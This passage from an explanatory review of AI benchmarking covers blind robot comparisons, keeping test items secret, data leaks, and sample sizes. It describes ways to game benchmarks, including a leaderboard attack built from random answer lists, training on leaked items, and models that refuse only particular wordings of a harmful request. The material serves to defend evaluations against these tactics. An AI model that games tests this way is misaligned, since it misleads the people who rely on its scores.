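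The blinding mattered because some testers had a stake in the result. Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, who co-wrote RoboArena, had helped develop π0-FAST-DROID, which turned out to be the strongest of the seven models.

The testers made 612 comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five models on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs, and ranked all seven by their average progress. The ranking from the blind comparisons was closer to this full ranking than the ranking from a conventional test, which used 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per model.

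Atreya and colleagues conclude that their method is more accurate, but the check favours their method because the comparisons and the full ranking used the same tasks, while the conventional test used different ones. A fairer check would have used a full ranking collected on a separate set of tasks at other laboratories. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a few hundred comparisons are enough to recover the ranking on a large and varied set of tasks.

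Developers in RoboArena cannot choose an easy scene, but they are expected to run their models on their own servers, which receive the camera images and instructions during the test. A developer could therefore save the images for training or change the model between runs. In LAGR, the teams also received data from each test, but they could not change their code between runs because they had handed it over.

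Atreya and colleagues point out that the testers' freedom makes it hard to change one condition at a time, such as the camera angle, so a failure is hard to trace to a single cause.

### RoboColosseum: 124 sites in 41 days

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran blind comparisons on a much larger scale in September and October 2026. They hired up to 30 full-time operators and sent four types of robot to 124 sites, including offices, parks, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. They tested five models built to control robots, including π0.5, and three general-purpose AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

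In the open track, an operator made up a task using the objects at hand and ran two unnamed systems on it under the same conditions. The systems were robot-control models that had trained on data from the same type of robot but had not practised the task. After 5,699 comparisons, each on a different task, no system had a success rate above 13% in any of six categories, such as stacking or handling cloth.

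The general-purpose models did at least as well overall as the specialised robot-control models. In 901 direct comparisons, the general-purpose model made more progress 394 times and the robot-control model 265 times, with 242 ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead by 11 to 12 percentage points on average, but Grok 4.7 was about 8 points behind.

The low success rates partly reflect the operators' choice of tasks. The systems succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and in 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. Operators entered these ratings along with the results, so watching two robots fail may have led them to rate a task as harder.

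The ratings matter because they also enter the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues use a Rasch model, a method from educational testing, in which the chance that system $p$ succeeds at task $t$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-\beta_t)}},$$

where $\theta_p$ is the system's ability and $\beta_t$ the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A system gets more credit for succeeding at a hard task than at an easy one. But with only two systems tried on each task, the results say little about how hard it was, and the estimate of difficulty has to lean on the operator's rating.

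#### A hundred demonstrations at the test site

In a second track, Nguyen and colleagues gave the five robot-control models a chance to practise. For each of 20 set tasks, people steered the robot through 100 demonstrations at the site where the test would take place. The models trained on these and then had 25 attempts at each task. Average success rates for two of the robots were:

| Model | SO-101, a low-cost arm | Franka, a research arm |
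|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% |

On the humanoid robot, no model completed any task even with the demonstrations.

The gap between these scores and the 13% score on the open track does not measure how much practice helped, because the tasks were different. The testers could have measured this by running the 20 set tasks both before and after the demonstrations.

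The ranking of the models changed too. MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score of the five in all six categories of the open track, but after practice it came third on the SO-101 and second on the Franka. Its makers had compiled the open-track training data for two of the robots, which may have given it an advantage there. A buyer who plans to train a robot on site should therefore not choose it based on results without training.

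The gap between the 13% in the open track and Physical Intelligence's report of consistent success in unseen homes can't be attributed only to who chose the setting, because the robots and tasks also differed. In the company's trials, π0.5 did four kinds of chore it had trained on, using a robot for which it had hundreds of hours of household data. In the open track, it controlled other robots and was tested on whatever the operators thought of. To find out how much the choice of homes mattered, independent testers would have to repeat the company's chores with the company's robot in homes they chose themselves.

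### What real places add and what they prevent

In a real kitchen, the light changes through the day, drawers stick, and the counter holds things nobody put there for the test. A simulator includes such variation only if a programmer adds it. Some of the variation is also invisible to a camera. Gao and colleagues note that a picture can show an object's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain. The robot also changes as its joints and grippers wear.

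Testing in unseen real-world places provides variety that the tester didn't have to think up, but the tester can't easily measure how much. VIMA-Bench assigns every item to a named level of novelty, whereas a food court in Singapore has no such label, and two food courts may differ from the training data in different ways.

Tests in real places also cannot be repeated exactly. After one robot moves a cup, somebody has to put it back, and it will not be in quite the same spot. Testers can reduce this problem by running the systems in turn, so that a change in the light affects all of them. Black and colleagues did this with the versions of π0.5, and RoboArena and RoboColosseum did it with each pair of models. The comparison is then reasonably fair, even though nobody can recreate the scene a year later.

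Large samples take a lot of operator time. If all 30 RoboColosseum operators had worked every day, each would have completed fewer than five open-track comparisons a day. Nguyen and colleagues needed fewer comparisons when they chose pairs of systems whose order was still uncertain. They reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, compared with about 1,000 when pairs were picked at random.

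Other groups have chosen repeatability over variety. Nguyen and colleagues mention RoboDojo (2026), which has 18 real-world tasks in standardised workspaces, and VLA-REPLICA (2026), a cheap set-up that any laboratory can rebuild. These let outsiders check a result. But developers can build the same set-up and practise in it, so a high score is no longer evidence that a robot can cope with an unfamiliar place.

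A robot can also break things, and its score depends on how testers count trials they stop or cancel. In RoboColosseum's second track, the testers stopped LingBot-VLA v2 after one attempt at opening a drawer because continuing was unsafe. They counted the 24 attempts it never made as failures, so its score of 0% on that task is based on a single attempt. Black and colleagues instead excluded trials they had cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes.

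Excluding cancelled trials can be reasonable when the cause is a broken cable, and counting them as failures can be reasonable when the cause is a dangerous movement, which is usually the model's fault. The choice can make a large difference. A robot with seven successes, one failure and two cancelled trials scores 70% if the cancelled trials count as failures and 88% if they are excluded. Testers should therefore report how many trials they cancelled and why.

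## Keeping software test items secret

Anyone who receives a software test item can store it and pass it on within seconds, so testers have to control who can see each item from the first draft until they publish it or stop using it. This control is called custody, and it covers who writes and stores the items, where the tested system runs, what leaves that machine, and what the tester publishes afterwards.

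Some well-known tests do not keep their items secret. The issues in SWE-bench, including those in SWE-bench Verified, are on GitHub together with their fixes, which may be one reason OpenAI's o3 could so often name the faulty file. Once items like these are public, they cannot be made secret again.

### FrontierMath: the funder holds the answers

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and a program checks the answers. The problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are at research level.

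OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch AI needed its permission to say so. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch planned to keep to itself. Many of the mathematicians did not know about the arrangement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

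OpenAI had also agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. In the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its word. But a company can benefit from having the problems even if it never trains on them. Its staff can test several versions of a model on them and keep the one that scores best, which is adaptive overfitting. They can also see which branches of mathematics need more training data. OpenAI's competitors can't do the same, because Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

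The holdout gives Epoch a way to look for such an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did on each part:

| Tier | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Problems whose solutions Epoch holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

In Tiers 1 to 3, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had solutions for, but in Tier 4 it did much worse on them. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. That is mildly reassuring, but only 53 problems were held back in the lower tiers. With so few, chance alone can produce a gap of about 15 points in either direction, so a real advantage of five or ten points would be easy to miss.

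Holding back only the solutions is also weak protection. OpenAI has the text of every problem in Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath and could hire mathematicians to solve them. In Tier 4, Epoch AI keeps both the text and the solutions of 20 problems secret, but it has to reveal the text whenever it tests a company's model on that company's servers. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* mentions one such test, a run of GPT-5 Pro through OpenAI's web app.

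### Three levels of access in ARC-AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation divides its items by who may receive them. ARC-AGI-3 has three sets:

| Set | Games | Who receives them | Where the system runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | Anywhere |
| Semi-private | 55 | The foundation, and companies whose models it tests | Mostly on the companies' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | The foundation and a few partners | On contest machines without internet access |

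Scores on the public games prove very little. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that, to demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying people's moves. The foundation never reports public scores on its official leaderboard.

ARC Prize requires every company to sign an agreement not to retain data from the semi-private set. It accepts in its testing policy that some data could still leak over time, so it releases a new version of the test about once a year. It also turns off web search during a test, because a model could send part of an item to the web in a search query.

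A commercial model service normally has to earn more than $10 million a month to qualify for this leaderboard. The foundation reasons that a company with that many customers is under pressure to make its model work well in general. The rule also limits how many companies see the items. But a company that large has a strong commercial reason to want a high score, so the agreement is still necessary.

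#### Comparing public and secret scores

When outside developers ask for verification, the foundation runs their system on both public and semi-private items and accepts the result only if the two scores are close. For ARC-AGI-2, the scores must be within 3 percentage points of each other. A system tuned to the public items should score noticeably higher on them than on the semi-private ones.

That limit is very strict for a small test. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the semi-private set has 120 puzzles. If a system can solve half of all puzzles of this kind, its score on a random 120 will be off by more than 3 points about half the time. Real scores should vary somewhat less, because some puzzles are easy for nearly every system and others are hard, but the rule will still reject some honest entries. The limit for ARC-AGI-3 is 15 points, which makes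 wrongful rejections rarer but can let a moderately overfitted system through.

The foundation also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked. This makes sense if the public items are easier, but the policy describes ARC-AGI-3's public games as harder. Suppose a system scores 60% on the public games and 70% on the semi-private ones. If the semi-private games leak, its scores might become 60% and 80%, so the gap would widen. And if a system improves until it solves nearly everything, the gap will close without any leak.

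The policy also contradicts the foundation's April 2026 description of the private games as much harder than the public ones for both people and AI. The foundation may have changed its mind after seeing more results, but outsiders can't check which description is right because they can't play the private games.

### Sealed servers and company servers

A tester can keep test items secret by running the developers' code on a sealed server, which has no network connection. Kaggle's code competitions work this way, and so does the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. The developers never receive the items and get back only a score, although the scores from repeated submissions can reveal something about the items.

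During its 2025 contest, ARC Prize showed teams their scores on the semi-private test set. It ran entries on the private set only once, after submissions had closed. Teams had to publish their code before learning their official private scores, so they could not wait for the result before deciding whether to share their methods.

Companies don't usually give testers a copy of their strongest models, so testers have to send their items to the company. Sculley and colleagues point out that testers then have to trust the company not to change its data policy, and everyone who handles the items not to make a mistake. Even if the company agrees not to retain the items, testers have no direct way to check that it complies.

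Some testers won't take that risk. *Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026) describes 321 public tasks for AI agents, based on Indian payments, tax, travel and customer support. The vendor, Navital Labs, also has 181 private tasks that it runs only on its own computers. This makes the private tasks safer, but it means they can't be used to test the Claude models that Bathla ran on the public tasks through Anthropic's interface. Bathla calls the restriction a practice and "not a technical guarantee".

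The two routes also allow very different amounts of computing. In the 2025 ARC contest, an entry could use about $50 of computing, while the foundation will spend up to $10,000 to run a company's model once. A higher score on the company route may therefore come from a stronger model or a bigger budget, and is not in itself a sign of leakage.

ARC Prize uses an arrangement between these two for open-source systems that need more computing power. The developers supply a program that starts with one click, and the foundation reads the code to check that it doesn't record the items or send them to an unknown service. The foundation then swaps in the semi-private items and runs the program, often on rented computers. Reading the code can reveal copying, but if the program calls a commercial model, the company that runs the model still receives the items.

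### Leaks inside the files

A sealed server cannot stop a system from using clues in the files it receives. In the radio-telescope contest whose timestamps revealed the answers, the files had a second flaw. The organisers had added artificial "alien" signals to real recordings and matched their average and spread to the background. But the code that made the signals used 16-bit numbers, which keep about three significant digits, while the background used 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. This left tiny differences in average and spread, which a program could use to separate the two classes without learning anything about alien signals.

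Sculley and colleagues describe two similar failures at Kaggle. In a contest on detecting advertising fraud, the organisers had accidentally sorted the data so that positive cases always came after negative ones with the same timestamp. In a contest on predicting how fast AI programs run, they had shuffled two parts of the data with the same random seed, the number that determines the order of a shuffle. Competitors found that the order of one part helped them with the other.

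Medical images can leak answers too. A hospital may use a particular scanner for its sickest patients, or a doctor may have drawn a circle around a suspicious mole. The size of an image file can also hint at the answer.

A tester can look for such clues by giving a simple program only the incidental information, such as file names, sizes, dates and order. If the program does better than chance, the files contain a leak. Bathla uses a related check, running scripts that try to complete the tasks without reading anything. On 50 payment tasks, two of these scripts completed none and a third completed two. These checks find only the clues that the tester has thought of. A program that looked only at file names and dates would have missed the number format in the telescope contest.

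### Private code and hidden safety prompts

Testers can build coding tests from software that was never public. SWE-bench Pro, which the AI data company Scale AI released in 2025, has 731 public tasks and 858 held-out tasks, and both sets come from open-source projects. The other 276 of its 1,865 tasks are commercial tasks from the private code of start-ups.

When the test came out, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved about 23% of the public tasks and between 15% and 18% of the commercial ones. The drop could mean that the models had seen some of the public code in training, or that company code is harder to repair or less well documented. The held-out tasks would make a better comparison because they come from the same kind of project as the public ones. However, the held-out projects are also open source and only the choice of tasks is secret, so a model may well have trained on the code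 and even on the repair.

Secrecy matters for safety tests too. A developer who knows the exact wording of a harmful request can train a model to refuse that wording while it still answers a paraphrase. To guard against this, the first full version of AILuminate, a benchmark released by the industry consortium MLCommons in December 2024, has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 hidden prompts for the official test. The prompts cover hazards such as violent crime and self-harm.

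A model that refuses the practice prompts but answers similar hidden ones has probably learned to refuse particular wordings. If it does equally well on both sets, it can handle at least new requests of the same kind safely. The hidden prompts cannot show how it would respond to a type of attack that neither set contains.

### Who checks a secret item?

Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice mistakes. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the problems, the figure rose to 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the page for the version released on 12 June. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

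According to the newsletter abvx, many of the errors were small slips, such as a wrong sign, an off-by-one count, or an answer copied incorrectly into the checking program. But when the official answer is wrong, a model gets no credit for a correct one. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that scores rose for all the models after the corrections, while their ranking stayed much the same. The faulty version was therefore useful for comparing models, but it understated how many problems they could solve.

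Epoch completed Tiers 1 to 3 on 28 February 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, so the errors in those tiers remained for more than 15 months. Digital Applied reports that earlier human reviews had flagged only about one problem in 20.

Publishing the problems might not have exposed the errors sooner. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Few readers would have spent that long checking somebody else's answer. The errors emerged once Epoch had AI systems review the problems, which it could do without publishing them.

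The Navital tasks are a useful comparison because they are public. Bathla found errors in the tasks and the grading programs, and after the fixes Claude Opus 5.5's total rose from 264 to 315 out of 321. That gain of 51 tasks is about four times the gap between Opus and the next best model. Here too, the benchmark's maker seems to have found most of the errors, but publication lets anyone check the corrections.

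For instance, the instructions for the payment tasks did not say how to lay out an answer, and the grader rejected some correct values because of their layout. With a more tolerant grader, Claude Haiku 4.5 would score 32 of 50 on those tasks instead of 26. Bathla left the official score unchanged but disclosed the grading issue, so readers can run the tasks and judge for themselves. Readers who doubt a correction to a private FrontierMath problem have to trust Epoch.

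Kaggle's experience is better evidence that openness helps people find faults quickly. Competitors could see the flawed telescope files and had a prize to win, and they soon noticed the timestamps. But this applies only to flaws that help someone win. A wrong official answer to a hard problem helps nobody, so finding it depends on someone being willing to solve the problem again.

A tester can look for faulty items without giving up secrecy by having a few people try them privately. Two people took the original ARC test's private puzzles, scoring 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one. If neither had been able to solve a puzzle, the foundation would have known to recheck it. The tester can also publish part of the set. Sculley and colleagues mention the FACTS Grounding leaderboard, which publishes half of its items. Outsiders can look for faults in that half, and a model that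 does much better on it than on the private half may have trained on it.

In mathematics, a tester can sometimes do without secret answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 open problems stated in the programming language Lean. Nobody has a solution to leak, and a computer can check every step of a proposed proof. Outsiders can inspect the problem statements, which matters because AI translated 18 of them into Lean and Epoch warns that there may be mistakes. This approach works only where a computer can check the answer. A test containing only unsolved problems also can't distinguish between two models that solve none of them.

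### Are competitions the gold standard?

Sculley and colleagues call AI competitions the "gold standard" for rigour in testing generative AI. They have an interest in the claim, since they did the work at Kaggle, which runs such competitions. Kaggle also belongs to Google, whose models compete with those of other companies. The researchers disclose this in the paper.

Sculley and colleagues' main argument is that thousands of teams in a competition can attempt the same new items at once, so nobody gets an earlier look. The host can run all entries on a sealed server, and competitors share much of what they learn. The median featured contest on Kaggle drew 1,400 forum messages in a year. Sculley and colleagues say this scrutiny exposes leaks quickly.

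But the leaks they describe all happened in competitions, and by their own account the organisers were competent and careful. Their list also contains only leaks that someone found and disclosed. A team that finds a clue in the files can gain more by keeping quiet until the contest is over.

Competitions also leave out many of the systems people most want to know about, because a sealed server can run only what developers are willing to hand over. This kept the strongest commercial models out of the Konwinski Prize. If Google entered a model in a Kaggle contest, Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, would be holding the secret items. Strictly separating the staff could make that acceptable, but competitors would have to trust the separation, much as ARC Prize has to trust the companies it tests.

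Some critics object that a deadline shuts out good ideas that come later. Sculley and colleagues reply that contests must extract nearly all the useful information in the data, because when they combined several contest entries, the result was hardly better than the best single entry. That doesn't follow, because if the leading teams all use similar methods, they will make similar mistakes, and combining their entries will gain little even if a different method could do much better.

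Sculley and colleagues also cite a contest on predicting how quickly mRNA vaccines break down. In four weeks, competitors improved on the best existing method by 25%, and the organisers later confirmed that the solutions also worked on much longer molecules. This is good evidence that one contest produced something of lasting value. Testing the broader claim would require comparing many contests with ordinary benchmarks to see which better predict performance in real use. Sculley and colleagues call for such research but don't provide it.

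Competitions are probably the best available way to keep test items secret from developers who are willing to submit their systems. If a commercial model stays on company servers, the tester still needs agreements, fresh items and a way to detect leaks.

### A custody checklist

The tester of the office agent, who has paid programmers to write new spreadsheet programs and tasks, could proceed as follows:

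1. **Tell the writers who is paying.** Before they start, explain who will own the tasks and who will see them. Don't let them try out drafts on a commercial chatbot, because that sends the tasks to an AI company.
2. **Keep the tasks from the funder.** If the agent's developer pays for the test, it should receive neither the tasks nor the answers beforehand. Put this in writing and publish the terms with the first results.
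3. **Limit and record the copies.** Keep a list of everyone who has had access to the tasks, with dates, including the people in the human trial.
4. **Check the answers independently.** Have someone who did not write a task complete it without seeing the answer. Investigate every disagreement before testing the agent.
5. **Look for clues in the files.** Shuffle the tasks, reset the timestamps and see whether a simple program can guess answers from file names, sizes or order.
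6. **Choose where the agent runs.** Use a sealed machine if the developer will hand over the whole agent. If the agent depends on a model on the company's servers, get a written no-retention agreement and use a separate batch of tasks that you are prepared to lose.
7. **Control what leaves the machine.** An office agent may send a screenshot to its model at every step, so the company could reconstruct the new program from its logs. Block web searches and all other connections that the agent doesn't need.
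8. **Plan what to publish.** Release a few sample tasks at the start, and report scores separately for public and secret tasks. Correct errors openly, with scores from before and after the correction. When a batch is no longer in use, publish it with the answers so that outsiders can check the earlier results.

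## How many items and how many attempts

A secret test set can still be too small to show much. Suppose a robot arm picks up nine of ten familiar objects and seven of ten new ones. The drop from 90% to 70% is a difference of only two objects. If novelty had no effect and the four failures fell at random among the 20 objects, the two groups would still differ by two or more failures 58% of the time.

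### The standard error of a success rate

Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, a single result has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent results has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the distance by which a measured success rate misses the true one:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the familiar objects this gives $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/10}$, or 9.5 percentage points, and for the new ones 14.5 points. Variances add when the tester subtracts one rate from the other, so the 20-point gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{9.5^2+14.5^2} = 17.3$ points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 14 points in favour of the new objects to 54 points against them.

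The error is largest when the success rate is 50%. At that rate, the margin is 13 points either way for the 55 games in one of ARC-AGI-3's private sets and 9 points for the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. The true margin for the games is probably somewhat smaller, because systems can earn partial scores, which vary less than passes and failures. Both margins apply when the score is used to estimate success on further items made in the same way. A tester who cares only about the 120 puzzles themselves can ignore the margin and check only whether the system would repeat its answers.

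Detecting a drop takes more items, because both groups vary and a real drop can look small by bad luck. Suppose the true success rates are 80% on familiar items and 70% on new ones, and the tester wants an 80% chance of noticing. The tester will treat a measured gap as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the gap to clear that bar four times out of five, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. With $n$ items in each group,

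$$0.10 = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2+0.7\times0.3}{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{2.80^2\times0.37}{0.10^2} \approx 290.$$

The same calculation gives the smallest drop that other group sizes can detect this reliably:

| Items in each group | Margin for a score of 50% | Smallest drop from 80% detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | More than 50 points |
| 55 | ±13 points | 24 points |
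| 120 | ±9 points | 16 points |
| 290 | ±6 points | 10 points |
| 1,090 | ±3 points | 5 points |

Comparing two systems on the same items requires fewer items, because those that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that pairs of well-known image classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures on average. If two systems agree that often, about 110 shared items are enough to tell a score of 80% from one of 70%. A tester comparing familiar items with new ones usually can't use this method, because the items differ. The office agent's sets A and B are an exception, because they contain the same tasks in two versions of one program.

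### Why more runs do not replace more items

Ten objects and a hundred attempts at each make a thousand results, but the formula above doesn't apply to them. Objects differ in how hard they are. Let $p_i$ be the chance of success with object $i$, $\tau^2$ the variance of those chances across objects, $w$ the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and $r$ the number of attempts per object. The variance of the overall success rate is then

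$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{w}{nr}.$$

More attempts on the same objects reduce the error from chance variation between attempts, but not the error from the choice of objects. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time with half of all objects and 5% of the time with the rest. If it makes a thousand attempts spread evenly over ten random objects, its measured success rate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. With only a hundred attempts, one on each of a hundred random objects, the standard error is 5 points. Cartman's day-long test used only 17 items, so the robot's success rate could have been quite different with another 17.

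Tasks that share a template or a program cause the same problem. If the office agent's tester writes 30 tasks for each of ten new programs, the agent may fail most of the tasks for any program it misunderstands. With a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same program, the 300 tasks provide about as much information as $300/(1+29\times0.2) = 44$ independent ones. Writing ten tasks for each of thirty programs would raise that to about 107.

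Repeated runs are still useful when a new item, such as a stranger's kitchen, is much harder to obtain than another attempt. The tester then has to average the results of the attempts on each item. Counting an item as solved if any attempt succeeds measures whether the system can succeed at least once, rather than how often it succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the system will solve about 89% of items at least once in ten tries. That figure is informative only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt, for instance by running a program's tests.

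### Testing many systems on the same items

So far each system has had one test. If a tester runs many, some will get lucky scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, begin with the simplest case, in which somebody fixes all $k$ systems before seeing any score. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray, puts the chance that one system's score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ at no more than $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The chance that any of the $k$ scores is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this total equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

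$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 120 puzzles and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ for one system is $\sqrt{\ln 40/240}$, or 12.4 points. This is more than the 9 points in the table because Hoeffding's inequality makes no approximation and has to hold for every success rate. For 1,000 systems, $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{\ln 40{,}000/240}$, or 21 points. About 345 puzzles, less than three times as many, would bring the margin for all 1,000 systems back to 12.4 points.

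### When each system depends on the last score

Developers rarely work that way. They submit a system, look at the score and decide what to try next. The first score on 120 puzzles can take 121 values, from 0 to 120 solved, and the developer might respond to each with a different second system. That makes $121^2$ possible third systems and $121^9$ possible tenth systems. The developer submits only ten, but the scores determine which ten, so a guarantee has to cover every system the developer might have submitted. With $121^9$ in place of $k$, the margin is 44 points, close to useless.

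Blum and Hardt show that the danger is real by describing a simple attack on a leaderboard for yes/no questions:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on these questions, and the vote adds up the small advantages. The bias grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, much faster than the logarithm in the earlier formula. With 120 questions and 1,000 random lists, the final entry would score about 95% on those questions and 50% on new ones.

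An analyst can cause the same damage unintentionally. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items. Each item consisted of 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst picked out numbers that seemed to predict the label in the training set, used the held-out set to confirm them, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the same held-out set. If the classifier had been built without using the held-out items, the error in its measured accuracy would have been under 1.4 points.

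Random guessing works much less well when there are many possible answers. A random grid of colours almost never solves an ARC puzzle, so a developer learns nothing from its score. But a developer with a working system can still keep each change that happens to raise the score.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to show developers a new score only when it is clearly better than their last one. The organiser chooses a step size, say 5 points, and then proceeds as follows:

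1. Score the first entry and publish the result, rounded to the nearest step.
2. Score each later entry privately.
3. If it beats the published best by more than one step, publish its rounded score as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Entries that score 60%, 63% and 66% would therefore receive 60%, 60% and 65%. The developer learns only that the second entry was not much better than the first. A score can rise by a full step only a limited number of times before it reaches 100%, which limits how much the developer can learn, however many entries they submit. In the attack above, most random lists would get the same reported score.

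Since the right step size is hard to guess, Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. The organiser compares the new entry with the previous best item by item, calculates the standard error of the difference, and requires the new entry to lead by more than that. If the two entries had different results on 18 of 120 puzzles, the new one would need to solve at least five more than the previous best.

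To guarantee that published scores are within 10 points of the truth for 1,000 entries, Blum and Hardt's formula requires tens of thousands of test items. But in an experiment with only 4,000 artificial items, the automatic version of the Ladder held up against an attack adapted to it, while ordinary scoring did not. Blum and Hardt also rescored 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the top ten barely changed. That contest had already shown little overfitting, so the rerun shows only that the Ladder would have done no harm there.

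A developer can get around the Ladder with extra accounts, each of which receives its own replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different method, in which the developer has the training set and the evaluator guards the held-out one. The evaluator sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of times the developer may overfit. For each system, the evaluator does the following:

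1. Calculate the system's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, give the developer the training score. To blur the boundary, add a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If they differ by more, give the developer the held-out score with some noise added, and take one from the budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

As long as a system does equally well on both sets, the developer learns only that it does. The evaluator can therefore answer an enormous number of questions, because only those where the two results differ use up the set. With this method, the simulated analyst no longer overfitted to the held-out set, and the accuracy she received was off by at most about 4 points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the numbers informative, she still found a good classifier. However, they used looser settings than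 their proof requires. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a rival method, points out that the reusable holdout can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, though the limit grows with the square of the set's size.

The method is a poor fit for tests of novelty because it assumes that a sound system will score about the same on the training and held-out items. If the tester has deliberately made the held-out items different, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with its private games, even a sound system will show a gap, and every question will use up some of the budget. The Ladder doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use training scores.

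### Why Kaggle's leaderboards held up

In practice, reusing test items has done far less harm than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared scores on the reused items in 120 Kaggle contests with scores on the items Kaggle used only once, for the final ranking, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The contests covered many kinds of data and method, and people had tried hard to win them, so this is strong evidence about tests of that type.

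Mania and colleagues explain part of the result by the similarity of the systems. They studied 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They found that two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected if the classifiers had made their mistakes independently. All 66 were right on 28% of the photographs and all were wrong on 5%. If a test set happens to suit one classifier, it will also suit a similar one, so testing the second adds little to the chance of a misleading score.

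They also calculated how many classifiers a tester could run on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one point of the truth. The limit is 257,397 if all the classifiers are fixed in advance and their similarity is ignored. Accounting for similarity multiplies that limit by about four, and by far more under a stronger assumption about which pictures are easy.

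Other explanations may also be true. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect using the Ladder. Mania and colleagues cite work by Feldman and others suggesting that overfitting is harder when a question has many possible answers, as in ImageNet.

The size of the test set matters at least as much. The calculation that gave a limit of 257,397 classifiers gives a limit of about four when the test set has 120 items instead of 50,000 and the margin is ten points instead of one. Roelofs and colleagues suggested that small test sets might explain the overfitting they did find, according to the peer reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference where the study appeared. One reviewer asked them to recommend a minimum size.

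### Language models and unpublished variants

The Kaggle finding is therefore less reassuring for language models, whose hardest tests often have a few hundred items or fewer. It is also unclear whether language models' mistakes are as similar as those of image classifiers, a question Mania and colleagues left open for other tasks. Developers may also see much more than a score, as OpenAI does with most of FrontierMath. Sculley and colleagues regard leakage and contamination as the biggest pitfalls in testing generative AI.

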